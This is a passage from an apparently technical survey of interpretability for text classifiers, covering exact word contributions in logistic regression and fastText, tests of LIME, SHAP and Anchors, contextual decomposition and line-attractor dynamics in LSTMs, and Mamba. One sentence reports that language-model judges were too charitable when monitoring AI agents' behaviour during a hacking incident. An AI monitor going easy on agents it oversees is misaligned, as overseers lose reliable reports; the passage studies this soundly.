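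|---|---|---|---|
| we | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| stand | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| against | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| all | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| forms | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| of | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| injustice | 4.0 | −0.9 | −3.6 |

The contributions sum to −3.3. An intercept of 0.3 brings the logit to −3.0, which is a 5% probability of fairness. The table also gives the effect of an edit without another run of the classifier. Deleting "injustice" would raise the logit to 0.6 and change the label to fairness. Replacing "against" with "for", if "for" has a weight of zero, would raise the logit by 1.2, so "we stand for all forms of injustice" would get a higher fairness score than the original. The cause is plain from the weights: "against" counts towards cheating whatever comes after it. (Many programs also rescale each text's TF-IDF values to a fixed total length, in which case deleting one word slightly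 changes the contributions of the others.)

The shortest n-gram that spans both "against" and "injustice" is the five-word sequence "against all forms of injustice". Its contribution would have to exceed 3.0 to correct the classification of this sentence, and "against every form of injustice" would need a separate feature with its own weight. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* that a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word sequences. The same vocabulary allows $10^{20}$ five-word sequences. Most sequences that do occur in a training set are too rare to learn from. Singh and colleagues counted 147,426 different three-word sequences in 8,530 sentences from film reviews, and 93% of these sequences appeared only once.

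### Correlated and rare words

Exact contributions do not explain why a word has the weight it has. Logistic regression usually minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which discourages large weights. At the minimum,

$$w_j = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the label of training text $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of label 1, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in that text. The weight of each word therefore depends on the errors that remain once all the other words have had their effect.

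Suppose "civil" and "rights" always occur together in the training texts, with equal values. The formula then gives them equal weights, say 1 each. Without the penalty, weights of 2 and 0, or of 5 and −3, would fit the training data just as well, because only the sum matters. All three classifiers give "civil rights" the same logit with different contributions, and each set of contributions is exact. The classifiers differ when a new text contains "rights" alone, since the word then adds 1, 0 or −3. In a medical example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), vaccination can have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

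A different problem is that rare words can get large weights from very little evidence. A word that occurs in only one training text gets the weight $(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij}/\lambda$, which can be large if the penalty is weak and the other words leave that text badly classified. With no penalty, the weight has no upper limit, because a larger weight always improves the fit to that text. TF-IDF increases the influence of rare words further. In a collection of 10,000 texts, its logarithmic factor is 9.2 for a word found in one text and 0.7 for a word found in half of them. This factor affects a word's contribution to the score of a new text twice, through the word's weight and through its value in that text. A username from a single odd tweet can therefore have more influence than "injustice".

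The model also has far too many weights to read through. The single words, word pairs and word triples in the film-review sentences make 257,978 features. A 20-word sentence uses at most 57 of them, so a reader can check a single prediction in full. To understand the whole model, developers usually look at the largest weights, but many of those belong to rare features when the regularization penalty is weak.

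### fastText

A fastText classifier also reduces to a table with one score for each word and label. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that these scores, computed in advance by multiplying each word vector by the output matrix, can replace both the vectors and the matrix without changing the classifier's probabilities. A text's logit for each label is the average of its words' scores for that label.

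Because of the averaging, a word's effect depends on the length of the text. Suppose "superb" scores 6 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable", while "film" scores 0 for both. The one-word review "superb" has a logit of 6 for "favourable" and a probability of 99.8%. Adding "film" halves the logit to 3 and lowers the probability to 95.3%. In a 300-word review, "superb" adds only 0.02 to the logit. Zolotov and Kung show that rescaling all the logits by the same positive factor never changes the top label. Rescaling can still push a text's probability below a threshold, which matters for filters that keep only texts with high probabilities.

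They also show that adding the same number to a word's score for every label leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 5 for "fairness" therefore favours that label only to the extent that the word scores lower for the other labels. The same is true of any linear classifier that ends in a softmax.

The proof leaves out n-grams, which fastText stores differently. To save memory, *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) assigns each n-gram to one of 10 million bins if the model uses only word pairs, and to one of 100 million otherwise. N-grams in the same bin share a vector. With the 93,921 word pairs from the film-review sentences, a given pair has about a 1% chance of sharing its bin. With 10 million pairs, the chance is 63%. A user can still look up the bin of any n-gram in a text and calculate its exact contribution, but cannot tell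 from a bin's high score which of its n-grams caused it. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), which examines fastText filters for language-model training data, describes this as an obstacle to tracing individual features.

Single words are easier to interpret, and their scores can reveal a shortcut. In the filter of DCLM, a project that selects web text for training language models, *Predictive Data Selection* found "Why" and "Answer:" among the highest-scoring words. The filter's examples of good text were largely questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* had to infer a similar preference for format from documents with extreme scores, but here the table of word scores shows it. FastText also adds one marker to the end of each document and learns a score for it. The marker's share of the average is $1/n$, which gives the classifier a way to use length. DCLM's selected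 documents average about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in a random sample, although a preference for forum posts could also explain the difference.

### Checking LIME and SHAP against the true contributions

Since a linear model's contributions are known, researchers can use them to check post-hoc methods. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, using notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, here multiplied by 100.

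Logistic regression on TF-IDF values scored 81.07, and BigBird, a transformer for long texts, scored 83.59. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 79.30. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, scored 76.50. Models small enough to read in full did worse. A set of 50 weighted rules scored 73.49, and a search for an optimal decision tree ran out of time and returned a tree that scored 51.02, barely better than chance. Three other methods for learning short rule lists or optimal trees could not finish on so many features.

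For one patient's note, Naylor and colleagues compared the logistic regression's largest true contributions with the top features from SHAP and LIME. SHAP's list had one wrong feature, "coumadin" (a blood thinner), in place of the token that stood for any number. LIME's list shared only two features with the true list, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive"). SHAP's error may come from its baseline. If SHAP compares a text with the average text, a linear model's Shapley values are $w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$, not $w_jx_j$. Numbers appear in nearly every hospital note, so subtracting the average would remove most of their score.

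One note is thin evidence, so Naylor and colleagues also applied two general measures of explanation quality. The first is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define for an explanation $\Phi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(x) - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The scores in $\Phi$ predict how much the output will change, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Naylor and colleagues added random noise to the TF-IDF values or word vectors of 100 notes.

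The second measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, among inputs within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Naylor and colleagues made 15 altered copies of each of 35 notes. Each token had a 10% chance of being swapped for one of its ten nearest neighbours in a word-vector space. Lower values are supposed to be better on both measures.

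| Model | Explanation | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | true contributions | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.0019 | 1.08 |
| EBM | true contributions | 0.0036 | 2.10 |
| EBM | SHAP | 0.0033 | 0.40 |
| EBM | LIME | 0.0035 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| BigBird | integrated gradients | 0.0344 | 21.50 |
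| BigBird | gradient | 0.0643 | 32.83 |

The true contributions do not rank first for either model, and Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive. The formula suggests a reason. If $f$ is linear, a change $I$ moves the output by $w\cdot I$, so the explanation with zero infidelity is the list of weights, not the list of contributions. For example, if a word has weight 2 and value 0.1, lowering its value by 0.05 lowers the logit by 0.1. Multiplying the word's contribution, 0.2, by 0.05 gives a predicted drop of only 0.01. Yeh and colleagues distinguish scores per unit of input from scores multiplied by the input, and recommend comparing the two kinds separately.

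The Lipschitz estimate does not measure accuracy either, since an explanation that gave every text the same scores would get an estimate of zero, which indicates perfect stability. When the input to a linear model changes, contribution $j$ changes by $w_j$ times the change in $x_j$, so the estimate for the true contributions mostly reflects how large the weights are. Exact SHAP values would change by the same amounts, yet the estimate for SHAP is less than a quarter as large. Perhaps SHAP was used to explain the probability, whose slope is never more than a quarter of the logit's. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the measure has no ideal value and use it only to compare methods.

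BigBird's much higher values are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Its distances are between sequences of word vectors, while those for logistic regression are between TF-IDF vectors, so the two sets of values have different units. Naylor and colleagues conclude that logistic regression has "substantially better explanations". The fact that logistic regression's contributions are exact supports that conclusion better than the two measures do.

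### LIME and Anchors on simple models

LIME did much better in a test on shorter texts. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compared it with Anchors, a later method from LIME's developers. Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction. It keeps those words, replaces each of the others with an unknown-word token with 50% probability, and requires the label to stay the same in at least 95% of cases.

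For logistic regression on three sets of reviews, Lopardo and Garreau took the words in each anchor and the same number of top words from LIME. They scored each set's overlap with the words that had the largest true contributions, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets). LIME averaged 0.94 to 0.96, while Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. This need not conflict with the hospital result, because anchors are usually short and so LIME was often tested on only the top word or two. Naylor and colleagues compared longer lists on a long note, where LIME must estimate many more slopes.

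The methods differ largely because they have different aims. One of Lopardo and Garreau's test classifiers labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave each a positive score, with the highest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", which is correct because that word is sufficient for a positive label. But it returned the same anchor for a classifier that checked only for "good", so a user could not have told the two classifiers apart.

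Anchors is also affected by repetition that makes no difference to the classifier. Another test classifier required both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!" the anchor contained both words, but with a fifth "very" it shrank to "good". This happens because all four copies of "very" disappear in 1 of 16 samples (6.3%), more than the 5% that Anchors allows, while all five disappear in only 1 of 32 (3.1%). LIME avoids the problem because it removes every copy of a word at once.

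### Are linear models transparent?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% to distrust. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

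This objection doesn't apply to the contributions in a linear classifier, because they are the calculation itself. But Rudin also requires an interpretable model to have a form that people can use, which often means few features, since people can handle only about seven items at once. A logistic regression on every word in a set of hospital notes has far more features than that. The 50 rules come closer, but using them lowers AUC by 7.6 points.

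Lipton separates three meanings of transparency, and linear text classifiers do unequally well on them:

- **Algorithmic transparency** means understanding the training procedure. Logistic regression does well here, since with the usual penalty it has exactly one best set of weights.
- **Decomposability** means that each part of the model makes sense by itself. A word is a meaningful feature, but the example of "civil" and "rights" shows that its weight may not be.
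- **Simulatability** means that a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. A reader can do the sums for one text but cannot take in 257,978 weights.

Lipton concludes that a very large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, adopts Lipton's three categories of transparency and classes linear models as decomposable. Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither would call a dense model with a quarter of a million weights fully transparent. But Rudin's case for choosing a simple model also depends on accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms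 differed in performance by at most 1%, and understanding the models helped the team correct the data. With text, how much performance a linear model loses varies by task. The loss was under a point on Reuters news when an SVM was compared with BERT, 2.5 points of AUC on hospital notes and nine points on single sentences from film reviews.

### Additive models built with language models

Some newer methods use a language model to build an additive classifier and then do without it when making predictions. Singh and colleagues' method, Aug-Linear, is the best-known example for text. It first passes each n-gram $g$ separately through a fine-tuned BERT to get a vector $\phi(g)$. It then adds up the vectors for a text and learns a single weight vector $w$:

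$$z = b + \sum_{g} w\cdot\phi(g)$$

After training, a developer can calculate $w\cdot\phi(g)$ once for each n-gram and store the results in a table. Prediction then takes only lookups and a sum, and the contributions are exact, as in any linear model. This approach helps most with rare n-grams, because similar n-grams have similar vectors and so get similar scores. Even n-grams absent from the training data get a score.

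The published version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), reports an average accuracy of 87.7% for Aug-Linear on four datasets, compared with 83.4% for a linear model on TF-IDF values and 92.9% for fine-tuned BERT. It also compares the models' scores for words and word pairs with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases. The rank correlation was 0.63 for Aug-Linear and 0.39 for an ordinary bag-of-words model. Both sets of scores are exact, so the higher correlation indicates that Aug-Linear's scores are more plausible, not more faithful.

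Aug-Linear can also handle the easier half of the texts and pass the rest to BERT, which lowered accuracy by only half a point on average. The texts passed to BERT then have no exact contributions. The table also does not show why BERT placed an n-gram where it did, so explaining where a score came from is as hard as explaining BERT. An additive model also struggles to capture combinations of words that may be far apart. In a related experiment on brain scans, for example, Singh and colleagues found regions that seemed to respond to "says" in combination with "me" or "you".

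Rules can bridge such gaps. CLIPPER, which Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, introduced in October 2026, asks a language model to write one short rule at a time from a sample of labelled examples. A separate program measures how much of the training data the rule covers. If $p$ is the weighted share of positive examples that it covers and $q$ the share of negative ones, the rule gets the weight

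$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The program then gives more weight to examples that the rules so far get wrong, and asks for another rule. To classify a text, it adds the weights of all matching rules to a constant, without calling the language model.

The resulting models are small, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules on tabular data, depending on the settings. On five text datasets, two for spam and three for reviews, CLIPPER made fewer errors than the best competing rule or tree learner. That is a modest standard for text, since Singh and colleagues found that trees did worse than linear models on all of their datasets. Kumar and colleagues also describe a practical use for such rules. Safety researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that language models could be too charitable when judging AI agents'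 behaviour. The researchers then worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages from a hacking incident.

In the running example, one rule could match any text in which "against" appears at most six words before "injustice". The rule's weight would be its exact contribution to the logit, and it would cover "against every form of injustice" without a new feature. It would also match "nobody spoke out against this injustice", an error that a reader can foresee from the rule.

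## What can be traced inside an LSTM classifier?

A word's effect in an LSTM depends on the words before it, so an LSTM, unlike a linear bag-of-words classifier, has no fixed score for each word.

### Single units

The simplest thing to trace is a single unit, meaning one entry of the hidden or cell state, by plotting its value over a text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) plotted units from LSTMs trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. One unit started high on each new line and fell with every character, so its value tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments. A quotation unit held its value for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

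Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found the best-known unit of this kind. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews, then fitted a logistic regression to its final cell state. One unit tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on its value alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When they fixed this unit's value while the model generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable if the value was positive and mostly unfavourable if it was negative.

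Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit and refitting the logistic regression. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on short film reviews and fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. They also fitted 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

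Donnelly and Roegiest refitted the classifier, so their result shows that other units hold the same information, but the original classifier may still have used the sentiment unit. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports experiments that kept the classifier unchanged and removed a sentiment direction, a weighted combination of many units, from transformer language models. In Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell by 37.2 points, while removing random directions caused no comparable drop.

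Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form the higher probability. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", zeroing one unit cut accuracy from 92% to 48%. Zeroing a second unit had a similar effect for singular subjects. When the verb directly followed its subject, zeroing any single unit had little effect, because many units carried information about the subject's number.

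Most of the units in Karpathy and colleagues' networks had no clear meaning, as Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) point out in *Beyond Word Importance*. This is not surprising, since an output layer can use a weighted combination of units as easily as one unit, so training does little to favor a separate unit for each property. A unit with a clear meaning may also be unimportant. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that units in image classifiers that responded mainly to one class mattered no more than others. The LSTMs with the quotation, sentiment and grammar units were all trained as language models, not as classifiers.

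### Splitting a prediction at the gates

Instead of looking for meaning in each unit, researchers can follow what each word adds to all of them. Applying the LSTM's update rule repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\odot i_j\odot \tilde c_j$$

where $\tilde c_j$ is the new content computed at word $j$, and $f$ and $i$ are the forget and input gates. If a word adds 0.8 to an entry and the next two forget gates are 0.9 and 0.5, then 0.36 of it is left.

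Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned these terms into word scores. They looked for phrases of one to five words that consistently scored high for one label, such as "not worth the money", and ranked them. The resulting rule classifier finds the highest-ranked phrase that occurs in a text and returns that phrase's label. On Yelp reviews it was 86.5% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. On sentences from film reviews, the rule classifier was 76.2% accurate, the LSTM 87.3%, and an older bag-of-words model 82.6%.

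These accuracies are measured against the true labels, not the LSTM's predictions. Because there are only two labels, they still imply that the rules and the LSTM agreed on between 82% and 91% of the Yelp reviews. The rules failed where the rest of the sentence changed the meaning of a phrase. For example, "gets the job done" triggered a positive label for a film that the reviewer called "a sleepy afternoon rental", while the LSTM correctly labelled the review negative.

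The word scores also mix words together. The gates at "good" depend on the hidden state, so in "not good" the term for "good" already reflects "not". Contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced, tries to separate the two. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits the hidden state at every step into a part due to the phrase alone and a part that involves other words:

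$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The cell state is split in the same way. Because a gate applies a nonlinear function to a sum, the method first divides the gate's value among the terms of that sum. It does this by averaging over the orders in which the terms could be added, as Shapley values do. It then multiplies the gates by the content term by term. Suppose an input gate is 0.5 from the phrase plus 0.2 from elsewhere, and the new content is 0.6 from the phrase minus 0.4 from elsewhere. The full product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The phrase's share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the other three products, which sum to −0.16, go to $\gamma$. After the last word, the output weights convert $\beta_T$ into the phrase's score.

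On film-review sentences, contextual decomposition's scores for single words had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a logistic regression, close to the 0.72 of integrated gradients. The methods differed more on phrases. Murdoch and colleagues collected reviews in which a passage making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method separated positive from negative passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Contextual decomposition was also the only method that gave "favorite" a positive score in "used to be my favorite".

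But human annotators had labelled those passages, so the test measures plausibility. It also favours methods that leave context out of a phrase's score. A negative score for "favorite" can be right if it measures what would happen without the word, as with "good" in "not good". Contextual decomposition also scores the interaction itself, by subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase. With the invented logits for "not good", perfect separation would give −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3. In the real LSTM, these interaction scores clearly distinguished negations of praise from negations of criticism.

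The separation is imperfect. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) warns that the method can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions, and that it only approximates the effect of particular words. In the method's equations, words outside the phrase can still change its score through the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues did not split because splitting it did not improve results.

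Layer-wise relevance propagation needs an extra rule for LSTMs because its proportional rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, not the factors of a product. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule for products of a gate and a signal in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. According to *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), the LSTM version gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if the product of a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 2.0 has a relevance of 1.0, the signal receives the whole 1.0. A word that acted only by closing a gate on the next word would therefore receive no relevance.

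The rule gave better results than a gradient-based method on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) later compared several methods on the same kind of task and on toy arithmetic problems. Arithmetic is a useful check because the experimenter knows which inputs determine the answer, as with planted shortcuts.

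### Accumulation along a line

All of these methods explain one prediction at a time. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead studied how a trained network processes any review. They trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network to label reviews as positive or negative. The individual units of an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews seemed impossible to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden state.

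They then searched for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves almost unchanged when the input is blank. They found about 500, which lay along a single curve running in the direction the output layer uses. This curve is called a line attractor because nearby states drift back to it. States on the curve stay where they are, so the position along it can store a number. In these networks, that number is the sentiment of the text so far.

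To measure how long the network retains this number, they approximated its update near each fixed point by a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point, $x_t$ is the input word, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of the next state with respect to the previous state and the input. Along each eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$, a displacement is multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ at every word, so it lasts for roughly $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ words. Displacements faded most slowly along the line, where $\tau$ was about 1,000, so 84% of a displacement is left after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. Displacements in most other directions faded far sooner.

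Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. If each word's push $s(x_t)$ is the same everywhere on the line and never fades, the final logit is

$$z = b + \sum_t s(x_t)$$

An LSTM in which each word moves the state by a fixed amount is a bag-of-words classifier, because word order doesn't affect the total. Suppose the state starts at 0, and "good" moves it by 2, "not" by −0.5 and "service" by 0. Then "not good service" and "good service not" both end at 1.5. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words.

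The line describes the network well, but an LSTM run entirely on the linear approximation classified much worse than the original, because the approximation was off by about 10% at each step and the errors built up over a review. A linear model trained directly on the labels was only about 3% worse than the original LSTM.

### "Not" and other modifiers

Recurrent networks classify Yelp reviews more accurately than bag-of-words models, and word counts cannot explain the difference. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied what else the networks use in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. When they shuffled the words of each review, the accuracy of their best network fell by about 4 points, to near the bag-of-words level. That network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but has two gates and no separate cell state.

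They first trained networks on a toy language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the values of the next four. Ordinary words moved the state along a line, as before. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, where the same ordinary word had a different effect. It stayed off the line for exactly as long as each modifier applied, which was one word for the first and four words for the second.

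In the Yelp network, researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. Most changed it very little. The exceptions included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero", as in "zero stars". Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in the states these words produced. The effect decayed with an average time constant $\tau$ of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other, so even the slower effect falls to a tenth of its initial size after about ten words.

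This suggests a classifier that is still simple enough to read:

$$z = b + \sum_t \Big(s(x_t) + \sum_p m_p(t)\,s_p(x_t)\Big)$$

The strength $m_p(t)$ jumps when a modifier occurs and then fades, and $s_p(x_t)$ is the change that a strength of 1 makes to the push of word $x_t$. In the example with a single modification, suppose "not" sets the strength to 1 and $s_1$ is −3 for "good". Then "good" moves the state by 2 − 3 = −1 after "not". Adding the −0.5 from "not" itself gives −1.5, the logit of "not good" in earlier examples. If the strength is multiplied by 0.7 at each word in between, "not at all good" ends at −0.5 + 2 − 3 × 0.49 = 0.03, which is almost neutral.

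To test whether the network needs the modifier directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the hidden state at every step. The network could no longer handle phrases such as "not awesome", but it still added up the individual words. Removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy.

They also found that words at either end of a review counted for more. The network's initial state amplified the first words, much as "extremely" would. A word's effect was also larger at first than after about 50 more words, and the review ended before the effect of its last words fell to the lower level. This emphasis helped little on ordinary reviews, but a similar sensitivity may explain a weakness that Donnelly and Roegiest found in the sentiment-unit model. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short film review cut the model's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that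 averaged the cell states over the whole review was unaffected.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added these effects to a bag-of-words model, with 400 modifier words and three sets of modified weights. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With separate weights after modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
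| With emphasis at the start and end as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full model recovers 2.06 of the 2.27 points (91%) by which the GRU beats bag-of-words, and it outperforms the LSTM. On IMDB, it recovers about 60% of the LSTM's lead. In the 2019 experiments, however, bag-of-words scored 88.53% on IMDB, better than all four kinds of recurrent network, so there was no lead to explain. Removing the modifier directions had the predicted effect, which is better evidence that the extended model works like the GRU than similar accuracy alone. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found much the same pattern when they repeated the main measurements on an LSTM.

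The rate of fading matters for longer constructions. In "we stand against all forms of injustice", three words separate "against" from "injustice". If "against" acted as a modifier and faded at the slower Yelp rate, half its effect would remain by the time the network read "injustice". Such fading may be one reason Constantinescu and colleagues' LSTM mislabelled the sentence. However, that network did not rely on the last hidden state, so it had less need to keep a running total.

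### More than two classes

A network that chooses among several labels has to store more than one number. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to news topics, star ratings and emotions. A network that sorted news into three topics kept its state close to a flat triangle with one corner for each topic. The word "football" moved the state towards the sports corner from anywhere in the triangle, so word order had little influence.

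Three topics need only two dimensions because, as with fastText, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the network can discard the total. In general, $N$ exclusive labels need $N-1$ dimensions. This held for up to ten classes in artificial languages and for four classes of real news, where the triangle became a tetrahedron.

Other kinds of labels produced different shapes. Five-star ratings needed two dimensions instead of four, roughly one for sentiment and one for intensity. "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars, and one "horrible" had a different effect from several milder words such as "poor". With two emotion labels that could both apply to the same text, the network kept two independent totals. To get this result, Aitken and colleagues had to balance the training data so that all four label combinations were equally common.

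They could predict the number of dimensions from the training data alone by counting how often each word occurred with each label and measuring how many independent patterns the counts contained. Strong regularization could reduce the number further. Later papers, including *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), take the same approach to classifying requests by what the user wants.

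### Newer recurrent models

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, and RWKV, which Bo Peng and colleagues introduced the same year, brought recurrent states back into large language models. In simplified form, one channel of a Mamba layer computes

$$h_t = a_t\odot h_{t-1} + b_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\cdot h_t$$

where $u_t$ is the channel's input at step $t$ and $y_t$ its output. The decay factors $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1, like a forget gate. Unlike an LSTM's gates, though, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $C_t$ depend only on the layer's current input and not on the previous state. Unrolling the rule gives

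$$y_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big[C_T\cdot\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T}a_k\odot b_j\Big)\Big]u_j$$

This has the same form as Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition, but the gates here do not depend on earlier states, so each term is the exact contribution of one position's input to the channel's output. Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf pointed out in 2024 that the numbers in square brackets play the same role as attention weights. These numbers are not exact scores for words, because a short convolution and the layers below have already mixed information from earlier words into $u_j$.

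In the GRU, "not" changes what "good" adds to the state. This modifier mechanism cannot carry over unchanged to a Mamba layer. There, what "good" adds does not depend on the state, so "good" can only change how much of the stored "not" remains. "Not" can change what "good" adds only if the convolution or a lower layer combines the two words. RWKV's state update is also linear in the previous state once the layer's inputs are fixed, although its decay rules differ between versions.

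Some interpretability methods also work on newer recurrent models. In 2024, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba and tested it on text classifiers, among other models. The same year, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose found that several tools developed for transformers also worked on Mamba and RWKV, including one that decodes predictions from intermediate layers. Neither result establishes that these models accumulate sentiment along a line, although Mamba's equations permit it, because a state entry whose decay factor stays close to 1 acts as a running sum.

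## What can be traced inside a transformer classifier?

An LSTM stores all its information about a text in one running state, which researchers can plot word by word. A BERT-base classifier has a separate representation for every token at each of its 12 layers. A word can affect the classification token directly through attention or indirectly through any other word, so there is no single path to plot.

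### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows all the paths through the network at once, dividing the logit among the neurons of each layer in turn while keeping the total constant. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated gradient times input as a basic form of LRP and checked whether the total stayed constant at each step of a transformer. It changed at attention and layer normalisation.

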